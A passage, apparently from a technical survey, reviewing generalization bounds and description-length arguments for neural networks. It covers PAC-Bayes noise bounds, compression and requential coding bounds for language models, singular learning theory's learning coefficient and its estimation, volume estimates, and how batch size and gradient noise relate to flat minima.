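Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error*, turned this theorem into a procedure for neural networks in 2001. They trained a network, and then for each weight they searched for the amount of Gaussian noise that lowered training accuracy by a fixed target, such as 1 or 5 percent, with the other weights held still. Adding noise to all the weights at once usually lowers accuracy by more than the target, so they shrank all the noise by a common factor until the whole network lost only the target amount. The resulting distribution Q is wide along the weights that have little effect on accuracy. Their prior was centered on zero, and they chose its width afterwards from a list fixed in advance, which adds a small term to the bound.

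The networks had two hidden units and were trained on 100 or 200 examples. The best earlier bound for ordinary networks exceeded 100 on these problems, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The new bounds were two to three orders of magnitude lower and stayed below 1, but they were loose and only weakly predicted when overfitting would begin. On one problem, the bound was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples, while the true error was lowest after about 6,000.

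The method fails for large networks because a single weight often has almost no effect on the training error, so testing weights one at a time shows little about how much noise they can tolerate together. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, instead adjusted the noise of all the weights together by gradient descent on the bound.

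They used 55,000 training images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and divided them into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9. They first trained ordinary networks with SGD to near-perfect training accuracy. Starting from those weights, they took 200,000 further steps, adjusting each weight's mean and standard deviation to minimize the sum of the PAC-Bayes term and a smooth stand-in for the noisy network's training error. They centered the prior on the random initial weights, so the distance term measured how far training had moved the network.

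| Labels and hidden layers | Weights | KL divergence (nats) | Test error of noisy network | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, one layer of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| True, three layers of 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| True, two layers of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| Random, one layer of 600 | 472,000 | 201,131 | 50.3% | vacuous |

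In the first row, 5,144 nats is about 7,400 bits, or one bit for every 63 weights. The square-root formula would give a bound of about 24 percent, and the two-coin version gives 16.1 percent. Across all the networks trained on true labels, the bounds ran from 16 to 22 percent, while a bound from held-out test images was about 3 percent. On random labels, the KL divergence came to 290,000 bits, so the code was longer than the 55,000 bits needed to list the 55,000 labels.

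The guarantee covers a randomized network, which draws new weights from Q for each prediction, not the network that SGD produced. In these experiments the randomized network made about twice as many test errors as the SGD network, and the theorem does not establish how the two are related. For true labels, the SGD weights stayed well inside the region that Q covers, so there was a wide region of good networks around them. This is the best evidence from this line of work for the flat-minimum argument. It shows that such regions exist and are large enough to matter, but not that SGD tends to find them. Dziugaite and Roy proposed starting further work with the question of whether SGD finds flat minima.

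The bounds are loose for at least two reasons besides the theorem. The noise in Q was independent for each weight, so Q fits a diagonal valley badly, as the 1990s methods did. Reordering a network's hidden units also leaves its outputs unchanged, so a large network has many equivalent copies, and a Gaussian around one copy leaves out the others. Dziugaite and Roy therefore suspected that the true bounds for their larger networks might be much smaller.

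### Codes for compressed networks

One can also drop the noise, compress the network into a file and put the file's length into the Occam bound. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) did this with a standard pipeline of training and compression, and got the first non-vacuous bounds for networks of practical size, though the bounds were far from tight.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the files much shorter by training in a form that is easy to compress. They fixed the random starting weights θ₀ and a random matrix P, both of which Bob can generate himself, and let training adjust only a short vector w:

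θ = θ₀ + Pw

Training then rounded the entries of w to a few shared values, which it learned at the same time. Alice sends the list of values, how often each occurs and the rounded entries. She also sends the settings that the researchers chose by comparing results, such as the length of w, so that the message length accounts for the search over settings.

For MNIST with all ten digits, the best network took 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits, and the bound was 11.6 percent. The bounds were 58.2 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90 percent error, and 93.5 percent on ImageNet, where guessing gives 99.9. The code grew longer when the data lost structure that the network could have used. On CIFAR-10 with random labels, the bound was vacuous for every length of w, since a vector long enough to fit the labels took more bits than the labels. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the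 same way made convolutional networks, which use the layout of an image, much less compressible, but made no difference to fully connected networks, which don't use it.

The bounds become much tighter if one trains a network on half of the data, centers the prior on the result, and computes the bound on the other half. This gives 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 40.9 percent on ImageNet. However, Lotfi and colleagues found that the KL divergence in such bounds often falls almost to zero, because all the learning went into the prior. The bound is then essentially an ordinary test on held-out examples, and it does not explain why training on the first half worked.

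They also trained with full-batch gradient descent, which has no gradient noise, and without any penalty that favors flatness. The best bounds on CIFAR-10 were 74.7 percent with SGD and 75.3 percent with full batches, and on MNIST they were 11.55 and 11.20 percent. If gradient noise made networks compressible, full-batch training should have given clearly worse bounds. The comparison is weaker than it looks, though, because both methods could move only in a small random subspace. The subspace enforces a short code with either method, so gradient noise may have had little further effect.

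Compression bounds have two general limits. Lotfi and colleagues' bounds favored networks with fewer weights, although larger networks usually generalize better, which suggests that their codes missed some of the simplicity of large networks. The guarantee also covers only the compressed network, rather than the original that people use. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, point out that nobody has bounded the gap between the two. Their alternative applies to unmodified networks and uses neither flatness nor code length. For a large image model with a validation error of 20 percent, it gives a bound of 30 percent. But the computable form of this bound depends on the network only through its training error, and no such formula can hold for networks chosen using the data. Such a formula would also guarantee low error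 for the network that Zhang and colleagues trained to fit 95 percent of random ImageNet labels.

In a compression bound, the search for the network adds nothing to the description length. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) used this fact in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, which studies language models fine-tuned by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. They trained a large update to a model, then trained a tiny update, with as few as one adjustable number, to imitate the result. The tiny updates were on average 14,796 times more compressible and kept 84 to 97 percent of the accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6 to 11 percent of what the fine-tuned models reached. However, the code describes only the final update, so the guarantee does not cover what the base model learned before fine-tuning.

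### Language models

Training text for language models does not consist of independent examples. Whole documents are roughly independent, but a modern model has hundreds of times more weights than training documents, so a bound over documents would require extreme compression. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the loss token by token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The bound concerns how well a model would predict each next token if only that token were drawn again and the text before it stayed the same. A model that does well by this measure probably also predicts new documents well, but the theorem does not prove that.

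The complexity in their bound is the length of the code per training token,

C ≈ (N/D) × b × ln 2

where N is the number of weights, D the number of tokens and b the number of bits to which they round each weight. The largest term in the bound on the gap is C ln V, where V is the number of possible tokens. Developers who divide a fixed computing budget well between model size and data use about 20 tokens per weight, whatever the scale. At 3 bits per weight and 50,000 possible tokens, Finzi and colleagues put the whole gap at about 1.8 nats per token, on top of a training loss of about 2. Guessing costs about 11, so the bound is informative but far above the gaps that people observe.

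They rounded models from the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 12 billion weights, to 4 bits per weight. The bound improved with scale because rounding did less harm to larger models and their loss varied less from token to token. They left the largest model out of the comparison because it could not be rounded properly.

Flatness matters here because the harm done by rounding depends on the curvature. Finzi and colleagues argue that larger models tolerate rounding better if the eigenvalues of the Hessian fall off fast enough, and they measured such a fall-off but did not explain it. The number of bits per weight stays fixed as models grow, so the main term of the bound does too, even if the larger models hold less information per weight.

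### Coding the training run

Blier and Ollivier's block-by-block code, called prequential coding, avoids this problem because its length does not depend on the number of weights. It takes more bits than coding the data with the final model, and Yang and colleagues call the difference the prequential regret. Finzi and colleagues found that in the Pythia models the regret grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so the information per weight fell with scale. They expected the regret to drop below the length of a 4-bit code only at 20 to 30 billion weights.

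Treating the regret as the model's description length is a heuristic, since Alice never sends a message of that length. Yang and colleagues gave it a firmer basis by proving that the expected regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, if one codes the weights with the distribution that training produces when the labels vary. The proof requires a condition that nobody can check directly, which is that the final network gives the training labels at least as much probability as an observer could assign to them from the weights alone. This condition fails for networks that underfit, and it can fail for networks that memorize so strongly that the weights reveal the labels.

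The resulting guarantee is for a fixed, finite test set, and it is numerically weak. For 95 percent confidence, the theorem multiplies the regret by 40. If the regret is about 45,000 bits, the length of Blier and Ollivier's whole message for CIFAR-10, the product is 1.8 million bits for 50,000 images, and the bound is vacuous. The evidence for regret is therefore mainly its correlation with the generalization gap, which Yang and colleagues measured in 540 networks on CIFAR-10 and 99 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10 the correlation with the gap in loss was 0.92, compared with 0.25 for an estimate of the information in the weights about the training set. Part of this correlation is expected whether or not compression is the reason, because the prequential code measures the loss on each block before the network has trained on it, and a network that does badly on unseen blocks will tend to do badly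 on the test set too.

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found a much shorter code that Alice could, in principle, send. They noted that prequential coding wastes bits in two ways. It encodes the exact training text, including all its unpredictable detail, and keeps using bits for this even after the model has stopped learning. At every step it also uses bits for the whole gap between the model's predictions and the true distribution of the text, although the model can close only a small part of that gap per step. A trained model can instead be described with a different text that teaches it the same things.

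Alice has a teacher, a model that she keeps training on real text. She and Bob each have a copy of a student, with the same starting weights and the same random number generator. They repeat three steps:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches of text. Alice and Bob get the same series.
2. Alice picks a candidate by a rule that makes her pick a random draw from the teacher's distribution, and sends Bob its number.
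3. Bob finds that candidate, and both train their copies of the student on it.

Bob ends up with the trained student without ever receiving the teacher or any real text. Each number takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits to send, plus a small overhead. For the biased coin from before, if the student predicts a fair coin, sending a particular sequence takes 1 bit per flip, but picking one that is typical of the teacher takes only the KL divergence of 0.53 bits per flip. Once the student matches the teacher, this falls almost to zero, whereas a prequential code would still use 0.47 bits for every flip.

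Sending a model this way would be infeasible, because Alice might have to search through about 2^KL candidates for each batch. But a bound needs only the length of a valid code. Qiu and colleagues computed the length by drawing batches directly from the teacher, which takes 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. They also proved that the real length would be close to the computed one, and estimated the difference at under 1 percent for a model with 100 million weights.

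With 20 training tokens per weight, the code takes about 1 bit per weight. On web text with about 50,000 possible tokens, going from 4 bits to 1 lowers the C ln V term from 1.5 nats per token to less than 0.4. The resulting bounds are tighter than 4-bit rounding would give even if it did no harm to the model. Because the code takes fewer bits per weight as models grow, the C ln V term also shrinks as models and data grow together, whereas with 4-bit rounding it stays fixed.

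Qiu and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 1 billion weights on web text and found that, at the same loss, the larger models had shorter codes. This answers an old complaint about compression bounds. An ensemble of several models also took fewer bits than one model at the same loss, despite having more weights. A larger network learns more from each token, so it needs fewer hints from the teacher. The codes leave out the architecture and the training procedure, which Alice and Bob share beforehand, and Bob has to do more computation to decode a larger model. Qiu and colleagues concede that part of the gain may come from this extra computation, and that smaller models might shrink further if more computation went into coding them.

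They also trained a model for many passes over the same 100 million tokens. The training loss kept falling, but the complexity term rose faster, so the bound was best after about one pass. The gap between the true test loss and the training loss also grew. This would be expected if the model mostly memorizes the particular text in later passes. The code length can't show this cleanly, though, because it never decreases. If the model learns something and then forgets it, the bits used to encode it stay in the message.

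The bound again applies to a substitute for the original model. The code describes the student, which was trained on generated text, so the bound does not cover the teacher, which was trained on real data. In the experiments, the student's loss on real text stayed close to the teacher's, making the student a much closer substitute than Dziugaite and Roy's noisy networks were.

### What this leaves for flatness

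Noise-based bounds measure flatness directly, and codes that round the weights still depend on curvature. In requential coding, the number of bits added at each step depends on the predictions of the teacher and the student, and computing it doesn't require perturbing weights or calculating a Hessian. Two students that made the same predictions throughout training would therefore have codes of the same length, even if one sat in a much sharper minimum.

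The claim that networks with short descriptions generalize therefore has better support than it did in 1997, but it no longer depends on flatness. A wide region close to the prior is enough for a short code, as Dziugaite and Roy's experiments confirm, but it is not necessary. Coding with such a region was also the looser method on MNIST, where it took about 7,400 bits for two classes, compared with 3,000 bits for ten classes in the random subspace. A short code is therefore not evidence that the network is in a flat minimum. To explain generalization by flatness, one must show separately that flat networks are the ones with short codes, and that training finds them because they are flat. Neither follows from the bounds, which hold for a network however it was found.

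The evidence against flatness isn't conclusive either. Qiu and colleagues compared their code with rounding and prequential coding, but not with a code based on the whole local volume. That volume reflects the many directions that barely affect the loss, and a Gaussian with independent noise measures it badly.

If a network can be described in L bits, it can store at most L bits of information about its training data. This is a severe limit for a small classifier, since 3,000 bits cannot hold the labels of 60,000 digits. But a language model with a billion weights, coded at 1 bit per weight, has a code of a billion bits, which is enough for many memorized passages alongside whatever algorithms the model has learned.

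## Counting bits when many directions do not matter

The formula that adds up half the logarithm of every Hessian eigenvalue fails for neural networks, because many of the eigenvalues are zero. This happens even in the smallest two-layer network, which multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b, so its output is abx. If the correct output is x, every pair of weights whose product is 1 fits perfectly. These pairs form a curve of zero loss, so the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue at every point on it, and the formula gives a description length of minus infinity.

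Leaving out the zero eigenvalues doesn't repair the formula, because a weight with zero curvature can still take bits to send. Suppose a weight w lies between −1 and 1 and the loss may rise by up to 2⁻⁸, or about 0.004. If the loss is w², the weight can move by 1/16 in either direction from 0, and sending it takes 4 bits. If the loss is w⁴, the weight can move by 1/4, and sending it takes 2 bits. A weight with no effect on the loss takes no bits. The Hessian at w = 0 is zero in both of the last two cases, so the difference between 2 bits and none comes from higher-order terms in the loss.

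Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different functions and the Hessian of the expected loss has no zero eigenvalues. Other models, including neural networks, are singular. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to extend the statistics of regular models to singular ones.

### The volume law

The central result concerns how the local volume V(ε) depends on the tolerance ε. If the loss is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, then as ε shrinks

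V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ × (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a version of λ for the neighborhood of a single solution, called the local learning coefficient (LLC), and describes it as the number of additional bits needed to halve an already small error.

For a regular model with d weights, λ is d/2, m is 1, and the eigenvalues of the Hessian affect only the constant c. Curvature therefore adds the same number of bits at any small tolerance, and each halving of the tolerance adds half a bit per weight at both flat and sharp minima. In a singular model, λ can be much smaller than d/2.

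*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the law with three kinds of loss function of two weights. The table gives an example of each, with both weights between −1 and 1 and a tolerance of 2⁻⁸. The last column gives the exact number of bits, calculated from the fraction of the square of allowed weights where the loss is within the tolerance.

| Loss | λ | Bits from λ alone | Exact bits |
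|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 8 | 8.3 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 4 | 4 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 2 | 1.2 |

The last two columns differ because of the constant c. Tightening the tolerance from 2⁻⁸ to 2⁻¹⁶ adds 8, 4 and 1.9 bits, close to the increases predicted from λ alone.

When the loss is a product of powers of the weights, λ is 1 divided by the largest exponent, and m is the number of weights with that exponent. For w₁²w₂⁴, λ is 1/4 and m is 1. For the two-layer network abx, if the correct output is always zero, the loss is proportional to a²b², so λ is 1/2 and m is 2. With the same square and tolerance, a loss of a²b² takes 2.1 bits, compared with 4 for w₁², which has the same λ but an m of 1. The logarithmic factor can thus matter as much as the exponent at realistic tolerances. The bit count also depends on the data, since the same network has an m of 1 when the correct output is x.

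Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964 that a change of coordinates can bring any analytic loss into product form, with a correction for how the change stretches volume. These coordinates are hard to find, so exact values of λ are rare. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gives the first exact algorithm that works for every polynomial loss in two weights. It also reports that λ can fall as layers are added to networks that reuse the same weights in every layer. In the simplest case, one weight is repeated in N layers and the correct output is zero, so the loss is proportional to w^(2N) and λ is 1/(2N).

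### Why a low λ might help generalization

Singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning, which averages over all settings of the weights in proportion to their prior probability and their fit to the data. The expected test loss of Bayesian learning exceeds the best possible by about λ/n nats for n examples. In a regular model, this excess is 1/(2n) per weight. A singular model can have millions of weights and still have a small λ, so the theory can explain why extra weights need not cause overfitting.

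The theory also predicts when a learner should switch from a simple solution to a complex one. To leading order, the description length of a solution together with the data is n × loss + λ ln n. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 10 and a complex one has λ = 30, but the complex one's loss is lower by 0.01 nats per example. The simple solution gives the shorter total up to about 20,000 examples, and the complex one does beyond that. Alice's choice between the list and the digit-sum rule works the same way, except that in her case the rule gives the shorter total when data are plentiful.

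*Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that all this holds exactly for Bayesian learning but does not directly apply to SGD. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) covers an intermediate case, gradient descent with random noise added to each step. The noise moves the weights from less singular solutions toward more singular ones. The result requires an analytic loss, so networks with non-analytic activations, such as the very common ReLU, which has a corner at zero, would need a separate theory.

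### A two-part code built on volume

Urdshals and colleagues proved that Alice can turn redundancy in the weights into a shorter message. She and Bob share a network architecture and a bounded space of weights. Before seeing any data, they agree on a finite list of reference networks, spaced so that every network the architecture can express lies within a KL divergence of ε of at least one of them. Each reference network gets a codeword of length

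log₂ (volume of the whole weight space / volume of the weights whose networks lie within ε of this one)

A network that many weight settings can produce therefore has a short codeword. Alice finds the network that best fits the data, sends the codeword of the closest reference network, and then sends the data encoded with that reference network. The regions around neighboring reference networks overlap, which makes the codeword lengths inexact, but Urdshals and colleagues argue that spacing the reference networks carefully keeps the error small.

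The best tolerance is proportional to 1/n. An error of ε in the model adds about nε nats to the data part, so a tolerance of 1/n adds about one nat however many examples there are. A finer tolerance would add λ bits per halving to the codeword and save almost nothing. Putting ε = 1/n into the volume law gives the length of the message beyond what it would be if both parties knew the true distribution:

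redundancy = λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

The leading term is λ log n, where λ = d/2 for a regular model. With 1,000 weights and 60,000 examples, λ is 500 and the term is about 7,900 bits. If λ were 100, it would be about 1,600 bits.

This volume covers the whole weight space, including the reordered copies of a network, unlike Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's box. The λ in the theorem is therefore the global learning coefficient, which is the smallest local learning coefficient (LLC) among all the best solutions. Training ends at one particular solution, whose LLC may be higher.

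The theorem holds in the limit of many examples for a fixed network. The bounded term depends on the curvature and the range of the weights, and it can grow with the number of weights. When weights outnumber examples, this term may well be larger than λ log n, so a low λ alone does not guarantee a short message.

The proof also requires that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, that the examples are independent, and that every possible outcome has a probability above some fixed minimum. Urdshals and colleagues call the independence assumption a severe weakness for language. One can treat each chunk of text as an independent example during pretraining, but this does not cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They also say the theory is too weak to describe most of what a base model can do.

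### Estimating λ for a trained network

Lau and colleagues estimate the LLC by letting the weights wander around a solution w* and measuring how much the loss rises. Their sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes small steps down the gradient from a random batch, adds noise to each step, and pulls the weights back toward w* like a spring. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at w*)

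where a higher β means weaker noise relative to the gradient. The sampler visits points with excess loss ε in proportion to the volume there times e^(−nβε). If the volume grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ recovers λ.

They tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which only multiply the input by a series of weight matrices. These are the largest networks with known values of λ, and the estimates matched the theory for up to 100 million weights. They also trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (which carries part of each step into the next) all lowered the estimated LLC and raised test accuracy. This fits the claim that SGD settings affect description length, but nobody knows the true LLC of ResNet18, so only comparisons between runs are informative.

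No proof guarantees that the sampler works on such networks. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows that the existing proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, and that linear networks with more than one layer violate this assumption. The paper compares five samplers on these networks and finds that some still recover the local geometry well. The best one scales each weight's steps according to the recent size of that weight's gradients.

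The estimates also depend on the sampler's settings. According to *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), the step size probably biases them. Too much noise lets the weights escape into another basin, and too little makes the estimate erratic, so *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) measures at several noise levels and extrapolates. In *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026), the estimate for one small network was 157 ± 57 with settings taken from another network, which did not transfer well. The estimate for one block of the same network was 147 ± 2, and the estimate for a single inactive unit was negative, although a true λ cannot be negative.

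Negative values can also appear when w* is not a minimum, which is common during training. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) shows that on a slope the weights drift downhill, so the average loss falls below the starting loss. Using the variance of the loss instead of its average avoids negative values, but random batches add variance of their own. In Cai's networks trained on MNIST, batch noise made up 77.5 percent of the measured variance at epoch 40. After Cai subtracted it, the measure reached a low in mid-training and then rose in all five networks. The uncorrected variance kept falling between epochs 40 and 100, so a researcher who relied on it would have concluded that the networks were getting simpler.

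### Bits per weight in language models

Rounding a network's weights gives a way to check LLC estimates without a sampler. Suppose we round every weight to a grid with spacing h. The volume of one grid cell is proportional to h^d. If a cell may be as large as the region within the tolerance, then h^d is about ε^λ, leaving out the logarithmic factor. The number of bits per weight, log₂(1/h), is then

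bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

Urdshals and colleagues present this argument as less formal than their theorem. It can underestimate the bits needed, because a cell can have the right volume without fitting inside the region. In the two-weight case with loss w₁², the formula gives 2 bits per weight, but rounding both weights on the same grid takes 4 bits each, because w₁ needs that precision and w₂ has to use the same spacing.

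They tested the relation on Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at various points in training. They clipped large weights, rounded all weights to a limited number of evenly spaced values, and looked for the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 nats per token. They estimated the LLC with four SGLD chains of 100 or 200 steps each. In every model, the smallest sufficient number of values rose almost linearly with the estimated LLC over a long stretch of training, with an R² of about 0.98.

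This support is weaker than it appears from the R². Urdshals and colleagues used checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 steps and excluded later ones because the original training runs seemed unstable. The fits also leave out some of the remaining checkpoints, which the plots show as faded points. Both quantities rose during training, so other quantities that did the same might have given a similar line. The formula also predicts a straight line for the logarithm of the number of values, but the plots show one for the number itself.

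The magnitudes do not fit, because the estimated LLCs are only in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. With a tolerance of 0.5, an LLC of 300 would imply about 0.00000004 bits per weight for the largest model, whereas any useful rounding on this kind of grid takes more than one bit. Urdshals and colleagues list unrealistic values among the main problems with LLC estimates, along with gaps in the theory of SGLD and an unexplained sensitivity to β, so they compare estimates only within one model, with the same settings throughout training.

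Other ways of compressing the models gave mixed results. With weight matrices replaced by products of smaller ones, models with a higher LLC mostly tolerated less compression, but in the 6.9-billion-weight model the relation leveled off late in training. Removing random attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, gave curves too rugged to compare with the LLC.

### Measuring the volume directly

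The LLC describes how the volume shrinks but doesn't give its size, which Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose estimate in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*. They start from the trained weights, pick a random direction, and search for the distance r at which the network's outputs differ from the original outputs by a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. In n dimensions, the volume of the region within these distances is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. Some directions have no effect on the outputs, which would make the volume infinite, so they measure it as the probability that weights drawn from the network's initialization distribution fall in the region.

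The average is hard to estimate because a few very long directions dominate it, and random draws usually miss them. To find these directions more often, Scherlis and Belrose stretch their random draws using curvature information that the Adam optimizer already stores. The estimate is almost certainly still too low, so larger estimates are better.

For a Pythia model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability is 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). That is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight, which is more than the 32 bits of the standard format. Either the estimate is far too low, or training moved the weights far into the tails of the initial distribution, where every region has a tiny probability.

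Comparisons between networks are more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. They "poisoned" one copy by also rewarding it for doing badly on a separate set of images, so that it fit its training data but generalized worse. The poisoned network ended up with the smaller volume, even when they measured volume on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. Its volume was larger for much of training and fell below the other's at around 30,000 steps, when the loss on the poison images and the loss on ordinary unseen images also diverged strongly. This is good evidence that overfitting of this kind takes more bits, though deliberate poisoning may differ from ordinary overfitting.

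Scherlis and Belrose's volume estimates disagree with singular learning theory about how volume scales with the tolerance ε. Their estimates change roughly as ε^(n/2), as they would for a regular model. For the 31-million-weight model, the exponent is about 15 million, tens of thousands of times larger than an LLC in the hundreds. They suggest that the difference comes from using KL divergence instead of the loss, or from the initial distribution, which cuts off flat directions smoothly. The method itself may also contribute, because almost every random direction runs partly along some steeply curved one. The radius r therefore grows as the square root of the tolerance, and rⁿ as ε^(n/2), however many flat directions there are.

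*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) makes the related criticism that measuring along straight lines misses parts of the region that only a curved path can reach. It still defends measuring local volume, because the full region may be infinite and may contain networks with very different test losses.

### Does the larger volume win?

Volume would explain generalization if training behaved like a random draw from all the weights that fit the data, and if most of those weights generalized well. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, tested this with small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1. To estimate how many weight settings fit the training images perfectly at each level of test accuracy, they used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. The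 table compares the most common test accuracy among perfect fits with the test accuracy that training reached, for their basic network on MNIST.

| Training images | Typical perfect fit | SGD | Full-batch gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 55.9% | 58.7% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 78.3% | 83.2% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 81.7% | 88.5% |

Trained networks outperformed the typical network that fits the training data perfectly in every case, but their advantage generally shrank as the data grew. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. They object to volume as a basic explanation because whether a network generalizes depends on the test data as well as the weights. They prefer to say that random weights tend to produce simple functions, and that large volumes are a consequence of this.

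These networks are tiny, and weights limited to two values have no curvature, so the results may not carry over to ordinary networks. Across three architectures, three data sizes and two datasets, full-batch gradient descent scored higher than SGD in 16 of 18 comparisons, though often by less than the variation between runs. So gradient noise is probably not why training does better than a random draw in these networks.

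## How gradient noise pushes toward flat regions

Gradient noise made little difference in Pakman and colleagues' tiny networks, but in ordinary networks the amount of noise seems to affect which minimum training reaches. The easiest way to vary the noise is to change the batch size, because averaging the gradient over more examples reduces its error.

### Large batches and sharp minima

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (2016), Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues trained six image and speech classifiers with small batches of 256 examples and with large batches of a tenth of the training set (5,000 images for CIFAR-10). They trained with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight, until the loss stopped improving. They repeated every run from five random starting points.

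The sharpness of each minimum was measured within a small box around the final weights, extending 0.001 × (|w| + 1) to either side of each weight w. Sharpness is the rise in training loss from the center of the box to the highest point a search found inside it, as a percentage of 1 plus the loss at the center.

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Worst rise in loss, small batch | Worst rise in loss, large batch |
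|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT speech | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Large batches gave lower test accuracy than small batches in all six cases, although training accuracy was above 98 percent with both. The worst rise in loss near the minimum was 9 to 220 times larger with large batches. Even at these sharp minima, the loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5 percent of the whole space in one example.

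Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise in small batches pushes the weights out of sharp basins, and that large batches are not noisy enough to do this. To test this, they trained with small batches for 100 epochs, saved the weights after each epoch, and continued training from every saved point with large batches. The large-batch runs that started from the first few epochs ended in sharp minima with poor accuracy, while those that started later ended in flat minima with good accuracy. Small-batch training had apparently found a flat region by then, and large-batch training stayed in it.

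But the two batch sizes also differed in the number of updates. On CIFAR-10, an epoch has 195 updates with batches of 256 and only 10 with batches of 5,000. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later experiments in which the accuracy gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted the number of updates. It also reports that training on ImageNet lost no accuracy with batches of up to 8,192 images, if the learning rate was scaled in proportion to the batch size and training started at a lower rate. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) recounts that the gap had seemed to remain even when training continued until the loss stopped improving. Too few updates could still be the cause, because the weights can keep moving along a valley after the loss has stopped falling.

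Keskar and colleagues' attempts to improve large-batch training also weaken the link between sharpness and accuracy. When they randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored the training images, the deep CIFAR-10 network reached 90.3 percent accuracy with large batches and 89.8 percent with small ones. The large-batch network's worst rise in loss was still 469, more than 50 times that of the small-batch network trained on unaltered images. The experiments are therefore better evidence that batch size affects sharpness than that sharpness lowers accuracy.

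### Noise that follows the curvature

The gradient on a batch of B examples is an average, so the variance of its error is proportional to 1/B. Each step multiplies the error by the learning rate η, which adds variance proportional to η²/B to the weights. Moving a given distance downhill takes a number of steps proportional to 1/η, so the total variance over that distance is proportional to η/B. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate should therefore leave the effect of the noise about the same. Huang and Deng point out that this rule leaves out momentum, which strengthens the noise, and that it breaks down at large batch sizes.

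The noise also differs between directions. Take a network with one weight w, output wx and loss ½(wx − y)². An example with error r = wx − y has gradient rx and curvature x², so the curvature h of the loss is the average of x². If the errors average zero and have the same variance c for every input, the gradients have variance ch, and the noise in a batch of B examples has variance ch/B. Inputs that make the output more sensitive to the weight therefore increase both the curvature and the noise.

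For a network with many weights, the same reasoning implies that the noise's covariance matrix is roughly c/B times the Hessian. For cross-entropy loss, c is about 1 if the network's probabilities match how often the labels occur. In *A Diffusion Theory For Deep Learning Dynamics*, Xie, Sato and Sugiyama (2020) compared the two matrices for a three-layer network trained on MNIST and found correlations of up to 0.999 between their entries. However, the argument uses the observed labels in place of labels drawn from the network's own predictions, and Huang and Deng warn that this can be a poor approximation in realistic settings.

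Now suppose the weight is near a minimum with curvature h. Each step multiplies its distance from the bottom by (1 − ηh) and adds noise with variance η²ch/B. The two effects balance when the variance of the weight is ηc/(B(2 − ηh)). Multiplying this by h/2 gives the average amount by which noise raises the loss:

excess loss = ηch / (2B(2 − ηh))

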